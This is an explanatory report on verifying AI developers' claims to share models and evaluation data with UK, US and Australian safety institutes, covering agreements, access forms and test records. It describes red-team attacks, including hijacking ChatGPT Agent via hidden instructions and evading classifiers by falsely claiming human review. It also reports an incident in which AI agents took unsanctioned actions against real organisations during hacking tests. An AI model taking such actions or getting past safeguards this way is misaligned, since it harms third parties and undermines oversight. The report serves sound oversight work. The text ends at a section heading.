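# Verifying AI developers' claims to share evaluation and usage data with government safety institutes

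## Background: who shares what with which institutes

Several governments run institutes that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The institutes do not build such models, so they depend on the companies that do, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Since 2023, these companies have promised to let institutes test their models and to share some of their own findings. Some of these promises are public pledges, and others are in memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which are signed statements of what two parties intend to do and usually have no legal force. Verifying such a promise means finding evidence, beyond the company's own word, that the company kept it.

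### The institutes

The oldest of the institutes is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff. It describes its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Much of its work is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network.

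UK AISI cannot make anyone hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that only new legislation would change this. The reporter Paul Sandle wrote in August 2026 that the institute gets models before release under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator with the power to compel access and set conditions on release. In July 2026 it praised UK AISI's technical skill but complained that the testing was not connected to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

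In the United States similar work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and changed its priorities. According to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows technology policy, CAISI now serves as industry's main contact in the federal government, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. So it too works by consent. It also had no permanent legal standing as of May 2026, when Tom's Hardware reported that lawmakers had introduced draft legislation to give it one but had passed nothing. (The agency has also headed the centre's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for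 Super Intelligence*, NIST, or CAISSI, so a reader may meet either name.)

Developers can now share models with US agencies other than CAISI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to build a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattack and defence. If a model crosses a classified threshold, the government asks participating developers to make it available for up to 30 days before any trusted outside partner gets it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Like sharing with CAISI, this is voluntary. A company can therefore truthfully say it gave a model to the US government without having given it to CAISI.

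Australia's institute is much younger. In May 2026 it was still "currently being established", according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which announced an agreement with UK AISI to share information, testing practice and research. By July it was already testing frontier models with technical partners, according to *AI Safety Forum*, a speech Andrew Charlton gave in Sydney as the assistant minister for technology. He said the institute works closely with regulators "without being a regulator itself". Australia's AI Safety Institute says it also monitors how people use AI across society and the economy, and that it works with frontier developers under MOUs.

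These three belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which also includes Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Members founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They adopted the longer name at a meeting in San Diego, where the UK also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network exists to make members' tests better and easier to compare. In July 2026 it finished its first guidance document, which covers topics such as choosing a benchmark and drawing out a model's full ability, as described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Member governments also run joint testing exercises with one another,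 for instance on how models behave in different languages, but when a company refers to a joint evaluation, it normally means one it ran with an institute.

### How the promises arose

In July 2023, leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety testing and sharing information about risks. That November, the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where companies and governments agreed to work together on testing new models before release. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a declaration on AI safety and a group of companies made their own safety commitments.

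In August 2024 the US institute announced signed MOUs with Anthropic and OpenAI that set up access to major new models before and after their public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explicitly linked the MOUs to the commitments that developers had made to the White House. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships continued under updated MOUs (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

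These sharing arrangements last only as long as the parties and their governments want them to. In autumn 2026 the White House asked developers not to give UK AISI new models before release and then dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days.

### Four things that companies share

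"Sharing with the institute" can mean access to models, results of joint evaluations, findings about risks, or usage data. A developer that promises to share one of these has not necessarily promised to share the others.

Access to a model means that an institute's staff can run their own tests on it. NIST said in its May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. For example, a developer might give CAISI an unreleased model that no longer refuses to write attack code, so that testers can measure how well it writes such code.

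The results of joint evaluations are easier to check than anything a company produces alone, because the company and the institute both take part and should both have some record of what happened. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described projects in which UK AISI and CAISI had helped to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards, as the lawyer Tom Whittaker recounts in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. On the British side, specialists looked for weaknesses and reported them to the developer, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

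Findings about risks are what a developer learned without the institute. In summer 2026, Anthropic said publicly that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Sandle reported. A developer that sends an institute an account of such an event is sharing a finding. Model access is a poor substitute for that account, because an institute could test the same model for weeks and never see the event happen.

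Usage data describes what people do with a product after release, normally as totals and categories rather than conversations. To take an invented example, a developer might tell Australia's institute that 6% of Australian conversations in the last quarter concerned health, up from 4%. An institute cannot produce such a number by testing, because the conversations are stored on the company's servers.

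### Questions a check must answer

Verifying a company's claim to have shared data means checking whether it shared anything, whether the data was accurate and complete, whether the data arrived on time, and whether it concerned the model that the company released. A company can fail any one of these five tests while passing the other four.

A hypothetical developer, Halden, runs twelve tests of whether its new model can help someone attack a power grid. The model succeeds in two and fails in ten. Halden sends only the ten failures to an institute and announces, truthfully, "We shared our results with the institute." The institute repeats the ten tests, gets the same numbers, and confirms in good faith that the results it received were accurate. Readers of both statements will wrongly conclude that the model cannot help with such an attack.

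Halden sent accurate material but left out some of what was due. An institute can check accuracy using the material it has, by rerunning the test, recomputing the average and looking for figures that do not add up. To check completeness, it needs a trustworthy list, from outside that material, of everything that should be there, because ten accurate results look the same whether Halden ran ten tests or twelve.

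Halden doesn't have to be dishonest, either. Perhaps an engineer thought the two successes came from a faulty setup and put them aside. Perhaps the agreement covered only "final" results without defining "final". If an agreement is vague about what a developer must share, there is no definite answer to whether the developer has shared everything due.

Even complete and accurate results can arrive too late. If Halden sends all twelve results the day after release, no one can use them to fix the model first. The agreements therefore emphasize access before release. A month of access is much more useful than a week, because some tests take days to run and the developer needs time to act on the results.

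It is hard to tell whether test results apply to the released model because developers keep changing a model until it ships, and often afterwards. Halden's twelve tests may all describe a version from six weeks before release, and further training since then may have made the model better at attacks. When safeguards are removed for testing, the version CAISI tests also differs from the public product by design. It is then more useful to ask whether the two versions share the same underlying model and whether someone tested the safeguards separately.

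### What an institute can see and what the public can see

Only the developer sees all of its evaluation and usage data. An institute sees part of it, and an ordinary reader sees much less.

| Question | An institute | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Did sharing happen? | Knows, because it holds what arrived | Knows only if the company or the institute announces it |
| Was it accurate? | Can rerun tests on a model it has, but cannot recount usage data | Can compare published reports, where both sides publish |
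| Was it complete? | Cannot tell without the company's internal records | Cannot tell |
| Was it on time? | Knows when the material arrived, but not when the company first had it | Knows the release date and seldom the rest |
| Was it the released model? | Can compare the test version with the public product, imperfectly | Usually has only the company's statement |

The institute has trouble checking whether the data it receives is complete, and its staff have little information to start with. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train and create the top models. People who do not know which versions of a model existed, or which tests the developer ran on them, are unlikely to notice that one is missing. They may also have reason to keep quiet about what they do notice,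 because an institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access to models takes a risk when it complains about that company in public.

The public has difficulty confirming even that any sharing or testing took place. In May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on still unreleased models, but it did not list them, so readers cannot use the total to check one company's statement about one model. The Star reported that UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

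Outsiders could see less of the testing in the United States as 2026 went on. In June Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report, from unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the new executive order. Later that month Senator Ted Budd wrote to ask two White House officials to let CAISI publish where possible. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) also noted that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers, so a company might hand over its model and not learn the full result. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Until someone publishes the framework, outsiders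 cannot check whether a company follows it.

Some of this secrecy has a good reason. In a piece for the international network, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about a test's aim and method, except for sensitive details such as chemical, biological or cyber test data and techniques for defeating safeguards. Publishing those details could help an attacker, and it could spoil the test because future models might train on the answers. These risks are a good reason to hide test questions, but a much weaker reason to hide the model's name, the date the institute received it or the number of tests, which an outsider would need to check a company's claim.

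## What the agreements commit companies to share

An institute must know what a company is required to share before it can say that the company has shared all of it. The obvious place to look is the agreement between them. Governments have published several of these agreements, but they contain much less than the announcements about them suggest.

### Australia and Anthropic

On 1 April 2026, Tim Ayres, Australia's minister for industry and science, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed a memorandum of understanding. The Australian Government (2026) published the full text online. Two clauses concern sharing. Clause 2.1 covers "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, with the stated aim of building a shared understanding of emerging capabilities and risks. Clause 3.1 covers "drawing on" the Anthropic Economic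 Index, the company's recurring study of how people use its Claude models, to examine AI's effects on the economy, especially in natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services.

Both clauses are sentence fragments in a list of ways the parties "intend to cooperate", so neither makes any party responsible for giving anything to another. An exchange could be a monthly transfer of test results or a single video call.

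When Anthropic (2026) announced the deal, it used much firmer language.

| Anthropic's announcement | Nearest wording in the MOU |
|---|---|
| "share our findings on emerging model capabilities and risks" | "Technical exchanges and collaborations" |
| "participate in joint safety and security evaluations" | None |
| "share Anthropic Economic Index data with the Australian government" | "Drawing on Anthropic's Economic Index" |
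| "collaborate on research with Australian academic institutions" | Anthropic "will also explore opportunities" to do so |

The MOU does not mention evaluating or testing models, so nothing in it matches the promise of joint evaluations. The promise to share findings matches only loosely with the MOU's technical exchanges, which could go on for years without the company disclosing what its own tests found. Anthropic already publishes results from the index and quoted some about Australian users in the same announcement, so officials could "draw on" the index by reading the company's website, without the company sending them any data.

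Neither the announcement nor the MOU promises Australia early access to Anthropic's models. Many readers will conclude that it gets early access, because Anthropic wrote that the Australian arrangement "mirrors" the ones it has with institutes in the US, the UK and Japan, which do.

The government's description is closer to what the parties signed. On its summary page, the Australian Government calls deals of this kind "high-level, non-legally-binding arrangements" and lists technical exchanges and help with studying AI's economic impact. It does not mention joint evaluations or any transfer of data, so the only specific promises about sharing are in the company's account of the deal.

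The MOU is "not intended to have legal effect". It lets the parties make separate arrangements for particular pieces of work, so a more exact document may exist or follow. Anthropic's plainest undertakings in the text concern matters other than data sharing. The company "will align" its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres, and it will support skills training for workers.

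A breach of the MOU by Anthropic will therefore be hard to find. The announcement is a better standard. If Australia's institute never receives any findings and never joins an evaluation, Anthropic will have broken a public promise. But the announcement has no deadline either, so the company could always say it hasn't done these things yet. For the first months it would have had a good excuse, since the government was still setting up the institute in May.

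### The American agreements

Outsiders can read only press releases about the American agreements. Neither NIST's August 2024 announcement about OpenAI and Anthropic nor its May 2026 announcement about the three later signatories includes the text of an agreement.

In 2024 the companies promised the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The announcement doesn't define "major". Developers release small models, cheap variants and mid-year updates as well as flagships, and a company could in good faith leave out one that the institute expected to receive. The announcement also doesn't say how many days before release the institute would get access. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to send the companies suggestions for making their models safer.

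By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated those two MOUs to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but NIST did not list the changes. NIST now says the agreements "enable" government evaluation of models before the public can use them. That may mean the same as the 2024 promise of access, or it may be weaker, and only someone with both versions could tell. NIST also wrote that the agreements support testing in classified settings, that evaluators from other agencies may take part, and that the drafters wanted flexibility to keep up with advances in AI.

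On 11 May the Reuters reporter Courtney Rozen found that the Commerce Department had removed the May announcement from its website. Visitors that afternoon got an error message, and the link later led to CAISI's own site. Taking down a press release does not cancel an agreement, and the wording survives in saved copies and in coverage by outlets such as MeriTalk, which reports on government technology. But the page was the main public evidence of what five companies had agreed to.

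A later pledge does not fill the gap. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's account of the pledge, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, says it covers internal controls and independent audits but mentions nothing about giving models or data to CAISI. President Trump called the pledge "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it.

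### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Trump's executive order of June 2026 is published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Besides the classified cyber tests, it gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The framework would let developers ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get early access. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. NIST has only a consulting role in designing the tests and the framework.

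The order gives the government access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", who may get it weeks ahead of the public. Press reports often describe the window as 30 days before public release, as Forlini (2026) does in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Suppose that Halden, the invented developer, plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April. The government's window could open on 30 January under the order, but under the press version it would open on 2 March, when the banks would already have the model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the window as the order does.

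The window of "up to 30 days" is also a maximum. A developer that gives the government one day stays within it, and so does one that gives none, because the order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance.

The framework was supposed to contain the details. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day White House staff went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only companies in the process would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether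 it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. No release had been reported by early December.

The known details of the framework come from people briefed by officials, as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers closed models (ones outsiders cannot download) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a particular model is covered. If a company releases a model without first showing it to the government, they can't tell whether it skipped a step in the framework.

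The same sources described some terms that would help with checking. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who had used them. Officials also encouraged companies to hand over versions as close as possible to the public release. An inspector with access to the logs could confirm that a model arrived and that people opened it. But the review involves officials from several parts of the administration and no single office runs it, so it isn't clear whom an inspector would ask.

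The programme also may not be fully voluntary. Ten days after signing the order, the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group only, and said publicly that the government had asked it to. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these events as proof that the programme is voluntary "in name only", though the think tank is a critic of the administration. Companies may well be sharing more than any public text requires. In July, as Forlini reported, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Without published terms, the public could not judge whether that was early enough or whether other models were due as well.

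### Britain's three memoranda

The UK has published the full text of its MOUs with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three are voluntary and not legally binding, and they cover public services, science and investment as well as security.

In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025), the parties agree that Anthropic and UK AISI "will continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks. Usage data appears in a list of opportunities to explore, which includes "leveraging" the Economic Index. Like "drawing on" in the Australian text a year later, "leveraging" could mean that Anthropic supplies data privately or that a civil servant reads a public report.

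OpenAI's terms are looser still. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025), the two sides "will collaborate" to understand and reduce risks. This "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, so OpenAI could comply without ever starting one.

Google DeepMind went furthest, in December 2025. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) has the company "providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models". It also covers an exchange of information on the models' abilities and their effects in the world, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. The access clause specifies who provides what to whom, but it doesn't define "priority", which could mean access before the public, access before other governments, or just faster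 replies to requests. The security clause lists no models, while the science clause names some of the tools that British researchers will get, such as AlphaGenome and WeatherNext.

The Google DeepMind text also has a fixed term of 36 months and bars either side from processing personal data for the other without a separate data-sharing agreement. UK AISI and the company launched a separate research MOU at the same time. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes it as covering shared access to data and ideas, along with joint publications, which outsiders will at least be able to count.

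Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published MOU mentions access to models for testing, yet both companies give UK AISI models before release. This access is the most important thing they share with the British government. It must rest on some other arrangement. For OpenAI, that may be the "existing partnership" with the institute that its MOU mentions, and for Anthropic, the partnership that its MOU describes as already running.

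### The Seoul clause

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the seventh commitment, companies commit to telling the public how they are carrying out the first six, which concern assessing and managing risk. They may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit, but they "should still share" those details with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

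The clause is a good idea because it lets a home government see information that is withheld from the public. But it is a weak duty, since each company decides what is too sensitive to publish and what sharing is appropriate. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, so they could also comply by telling the US government everything and the British and Australian governments nothing. And because the clause is about how a company handles risk, it doesn't require anyone to hand over a model or usage data.

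What would a serious version contain? Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, worked through one part of the question, namely what a company could disclose before it starts training a model. His list includes:

- the expected start and end dates of training, and how much computing power it will use
- a description of the training data, for instance whether it contains biological sequences
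- the expected abilities of the model, and how the company will watch for surprises during training
- where the computers are, who owns them, and how the company protects them
- which internal teams and outside bodies will test the model, with what resources and for how long

Officials can check these figures against one another, because more computing power, more data and longer training generally produce a more capable model, in ways that researchers can roughly predict. If a company reports an enormous training run but forecasts a modest model, officials have a reason to ask questions. They can check the information about testers against later events. For example, if a company says in January that two outside groups will have six weeks with its model, officials can compare that plan with what happened in June.

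The same approach would have revealed Halden's missing results. If Halden had told the institute in advance that it would run twelve tests, the institute would have noticed that it received results from only ten.

Belfield takes companies' objections to reporting seriously. To the objection that it is a burden, he answers that companies already hold all this information and that writing it down would cost a small fraction of a training run. Details of security measures could help an attacker, so he would share those only with governments. He is less sure about commercial secrets, because training dates and computing power could reveal a company's costs and release plans to its rivals. He concludes that someone must weigh this risk against the public benefit in each case.

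The items on this list are proposals for what companies could share. The Seoul clause doesn't require any of them, and a company that disclosed none before training could still claim to have acted "as appropriate".

### What a checkable clause needs

It helps to write down what a good clause would look like. Halden and an institute might agree on this:

> Halden will give the institute access to every model it plans to offer to the public, at least 21 days before release. The institute will have access through a private connection, with safeguards switched off. Both sides will sign a dated receipt that identifies the model version. If Halden misses a deadline, the institute will publish that fact within a week.

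Removing any part of the commitment would make some check impossible. Without "every model", no one could tell whether Halden had left one out. Without "the institute", Halden could comply by giving the model to another agency. Without the 21 days, it could comply by giving access on the morning of release. If the commitment didn't specify the model's form, Halden could supply a heavily filtered version that refuses to answer the testers' questions. The receipt provides a record if the two sides later disagree about what happened, or if an auditor who was not there needs to check. Publishing a missed deadline gives Halden a reason to meet the next one.

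So any clause should specify who gives what to whom, by when, in what form and with what record, and what happens after a failure. The table shows which of these points each agreement covers. "Not public" means that the point is missing from NIST's announcements, though the agreement itself may cover it.

| Agreement | From whom, to whom | What | By when | Form and record | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
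| Australia–Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic and safety institutions, no direction given | "Technical exchanges"; use of the Economic Index | No date | None | Nothing |
| US institute with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | Companies to institute | "Major new models" | Before and after release, no number of days | Not public | Not public |
| CAISI with five developers, 2026 | Developers to CAISI | Models for evaluation | Before and after release, no number of days | Safeguards often reduced or removed; record not public | Not public |
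| Executive Order 14409 and framework | Developers to the federal government | Models above a classified threshold | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Access logs, according to Axios' sources | Nothing in the order; framework unpublished |
| UK–Anthropic, 2025 | Both sides, no direction given | Joint research; use of the Economic Index | No date | None | Nothing |
| UK–OpenAI, 2025 | Both sides, no direction given | A possible information-sharing programme | No date | None | Nothing |
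| UK–Google DeepMind, 2025 | Google DeepMind to UK AISI | "Priority technical access"; information | Within 36 months, no date for any model | Separate agreement for personal data; no record of access | Nothing |
| Seoul commitment VII, 2024 | Companies to trusted actors, including home governments | Details too sensitive to publish | "As appropriate" | None | Nothing |

No agreement in the table would let an outsider show that a company had failed to share a particular model on time. Among the published texts, the UK–Google DeepMind MOU comes closest. The CAISI agreements may commit companies to more than the press releases describe, since contracts usually contain more detail. If so, CAISI can check commitments that outsiders can't.

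### Are loose terms a mistake?

Governments have some good reasons to sign loosely worded agreements. AI changes quickly, and an exact list of what to share would soon be out of date. An agreement drafted in 2024 around chemical weapons might not have covered the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, in which their models had hacked into other companies. A vague phrase like "technical exchanges" covers unexpected developments. Loose terms may also help build trust, because engineers are more likely to mention an awkward early result if they don't expect a penalty for it.

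The strongest reason for keeping the agreements loose is probably that companies have to be willing to sign them. None of the three institutes can compel a company to share, so a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to sign. Australia's government also wanted investment and good relations with AI companies, and it hoped to sign similar deals with others. Loose agreements have also led to real testing, since CAISI could hardly have evaluated unreleased models without their developers' help.

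Critics reply that an agreement with no binding obligations is not worth much. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* complained that the British deal "doesn't tie anyone down", including the government. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quoted, objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, went further and called for the kind of mandatory body that the executive order rules out.

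Vagueness also gives officials power. The Center for American Progress warns that without public rules, an administration could hold back one company's model and let a competitor's through, and outsiders would never find out. Companies that have seen the framework already have an advantage over those that haven't. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open models were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

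The arguments from speed and trust justify leaving open only what is shared. A delivery date, a named recipient and a signed receipt do not go out of date when models improve, and they would be almost no burden for a company. Penalties are harder to include, because a company might well refuse to sign if a missed deadline led to a fine. The most that a voluntary agreement can realistically include is a public notice that a model did not arrive, and even that could put some companies off. But Anthropic made Australia a plain promise about data centres, and Google DeepMind agreed to a fixed term and a strict rule on personal data with Britain, so exact wording doesn't by itself drive these companies away.

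## What institutes receive when they test a model

In each test, a company supplies a particular model, testers spend a certain number of days on it, and both sides keep records. Anyone with access to those records can use them to settle questions about sharing that the vague agreements leave open.

### Notice of a new model

A pre-release test starts when the company tells the institute that a model is coming. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which UK AISI wrote before changing its name in February 2025, describes what the institute does next. It gives each company and each pre-release test its own code name, and only staff on a named list can see the material. Before anyone uses the model, the institute writes and approves its planned experiments and a draft of the report. An inspector with access to these files could learn who worked on a test and compare the planned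 experiments with those staff ran. The company should have its own dated copy of its notice to the institute.

If the company doesn't notify the institute about a model, neither side has anything to file. UK AISI tries to test models that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and it can estimate which those are from the computing power used to train them. But only the developer knows how much computing power was used to train an unannounced model.

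### Forms of access

Next the company decides what the testers can use. The examples in the table come from three company documents, which give a good idea of the range. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described months of security work with the two institutes on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the report it published with that model in spring 2026, described later tests.

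| Form of access | What testers can learn from it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the model behaves for customers | CAISI attacked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent after its release |
| A private connection to the planned release version | How the product will probably behave | OpenAI gave both institutes a "representative launch checkpoint" of GPT-5.5 |
| A version that seldom refuses | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | OpenAI gave both institutes such a version of GPT-5.5 |
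| Safeguards that can be off or on separately | Which layer stops an attack | OpenAI switched off selected protections for UK AISI |
| The safeguards' own reasoning or scores | Why a filter missed something | UK AISI read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models; Anthropic showed testers its filters' scores |
| Internal documents | Where to look for weaknesses | Anthropic supplied lists of known vulnerabilities |

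A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from one point in its development. When CAISI's experts tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills, they used the launch version and switched to a less restricted checkpoint when the launch version refused.

UK AISI also asked for the ability to fine-tune models, which means training them further on a narrow task, as a determined attacker might. Neither company's 2025 post mentions this. A test without fine-tuning can still be good, but it may underestimate what the model could do if someone retrained it.

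Both sides should know which version the company promised and when the connection opened, but the settings are on the company's computers. Without technical proof of the model's identity, the testers see a version name and have to trust that it matches the model they are testing.

UK AISI has also wanted companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests. This keeps the test questions private but leaves the institute with the only full record. If the company and the institute later disagreed about what the model had done, the company would have no copy to compare with the institute's.

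### Time

UK AISI's early plan had three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they raise concerns, specialists spend another week or two looking for new ways to attack the model or draw out its abilities. The most intensive tests take several weeks and may include studies of how much the model helps people with a harmful task. Testing a model that caused concern at every level could take more than a month, longer than the 30-day maximum in President Trump's executive order.

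The institute was also considering doing most of its work on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one due for release. That would give it more time, but it said the definition of "similar" was still an open question.

Companies and institutes know how long a test lasted but seldom publish it. OpenAI wrote in a system card that SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, in versions that differed slightly from the released model. The same card gives no dates for CAISI's or UK AISI's access, so readers cannot tell whether the two governments had more time or less.

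### Tests and logs

Once testing begins, the institute produces most of the evidence itself. The international network of institutes, NAAIMES for short, set out what testers should keep in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance that it finished in July. Testers should keep:

- full logs of what went into the model and what came out, and of how any automated grader marked the answers
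- the model's version and the provider that ran it
- the exact version of the test code, with the settings, prompts and scoring rules
- whether safeguards were on or off, and any attempts to get round them
- a label on each run, showing whether it was a trial, part of the preparation or a final test

A score means little without these details. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks when it had five attempts at each, and 66.7% when it had one. A company could truthfully quote either figure. The margins of error were also large, about 13 and 16 percentage points, so the test could not distinguish between models of nearly equal skill.

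The labels would help an inspector check the institute's own honesty. If the files contained four final runs but the report described only three, the inspector would know to ask about the fourth.

NAAIMES also warns that a model may perform badly because of a fault in how it is run. Testers should compare a few early results with scores published by the developer or by others and look into large differences. Before release, though, often only the developer has scores. The comparison can catch an accidental fault, but it is little use against a developer that supplied a weak version of the model with matching scores.

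The guidance is advisory and mainly covers automated question-and-answer tests. It doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, and it refers testers to other documents for problems specific to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Its list of things to record doesn't include the date the company supplied the model, so a tester could follow the guidance fully and still be unable to show that access came late.

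An accident in 2026 showed how much an institute can recover from its logs. On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a machine used for hacking tests. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had run the exercise 122 times on seven models. After automated scans and expert review of the transcripts, they found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 runs. They traced 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

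UK AISI could identify which model had taken which actions, in which run and with which filters off. With records like these, an institute could contradict a company that misdescribed a test. But the actions began on 25 July, and nobody noticed for three days because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran. It then began reviewing older tests for similar behaviour.

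### Findings and fixes in 2025

The institute next sends its findings to the company. In 2025 this was a months-long exchange. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, OpenAI changed its safeguards, and UK AISI tested them again.

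CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and browse websites for its user. It used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after release. CAISI found two flaws that at first seemed harmless and combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through hidden instructions. About half the time, this let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

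Both institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to misuse its models. The testers got past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the request. Another attack disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned the system instead of fixing that one weakness.

Work like this should leave matching records. The institute has its report of each flaw, the company has that report and a record of the change it made in response, and a second test shows whether the change worked. An auditor with both sets of records could check which flaws the company had fixed.

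The public record is less complete. OpenAI wrote that "some" of UK AISI's reports led to product changes, some to changes in how it enforces its policies, and some to further training of its filters. It gave no numbers, so readers can't tell whether it fixed every problem reported. Anthropic presented its five kinds of vulnerability as examples, and its only comment on the most recent attack was that it was using the result to improve its safeguards.

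The institutes published much less. The AI Security Institute confirmed that both companies had provided "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and referred readers to the companies' posts for the rest. Two weeks after those posts, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did the same. It credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" but didn't name any.

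These statements still confirm that the work happened and that access went well beyond what customers get. They also lend the account some credibility, because an institute would be embarrassed to recommend one it knew to be false, but they don't confirm each detail. Even UK AISI's favourable opinion that the safeguards became substantially stronger appears only in OpenAI's post.

### The fix for GPT-5.5 that UK AISI could not check

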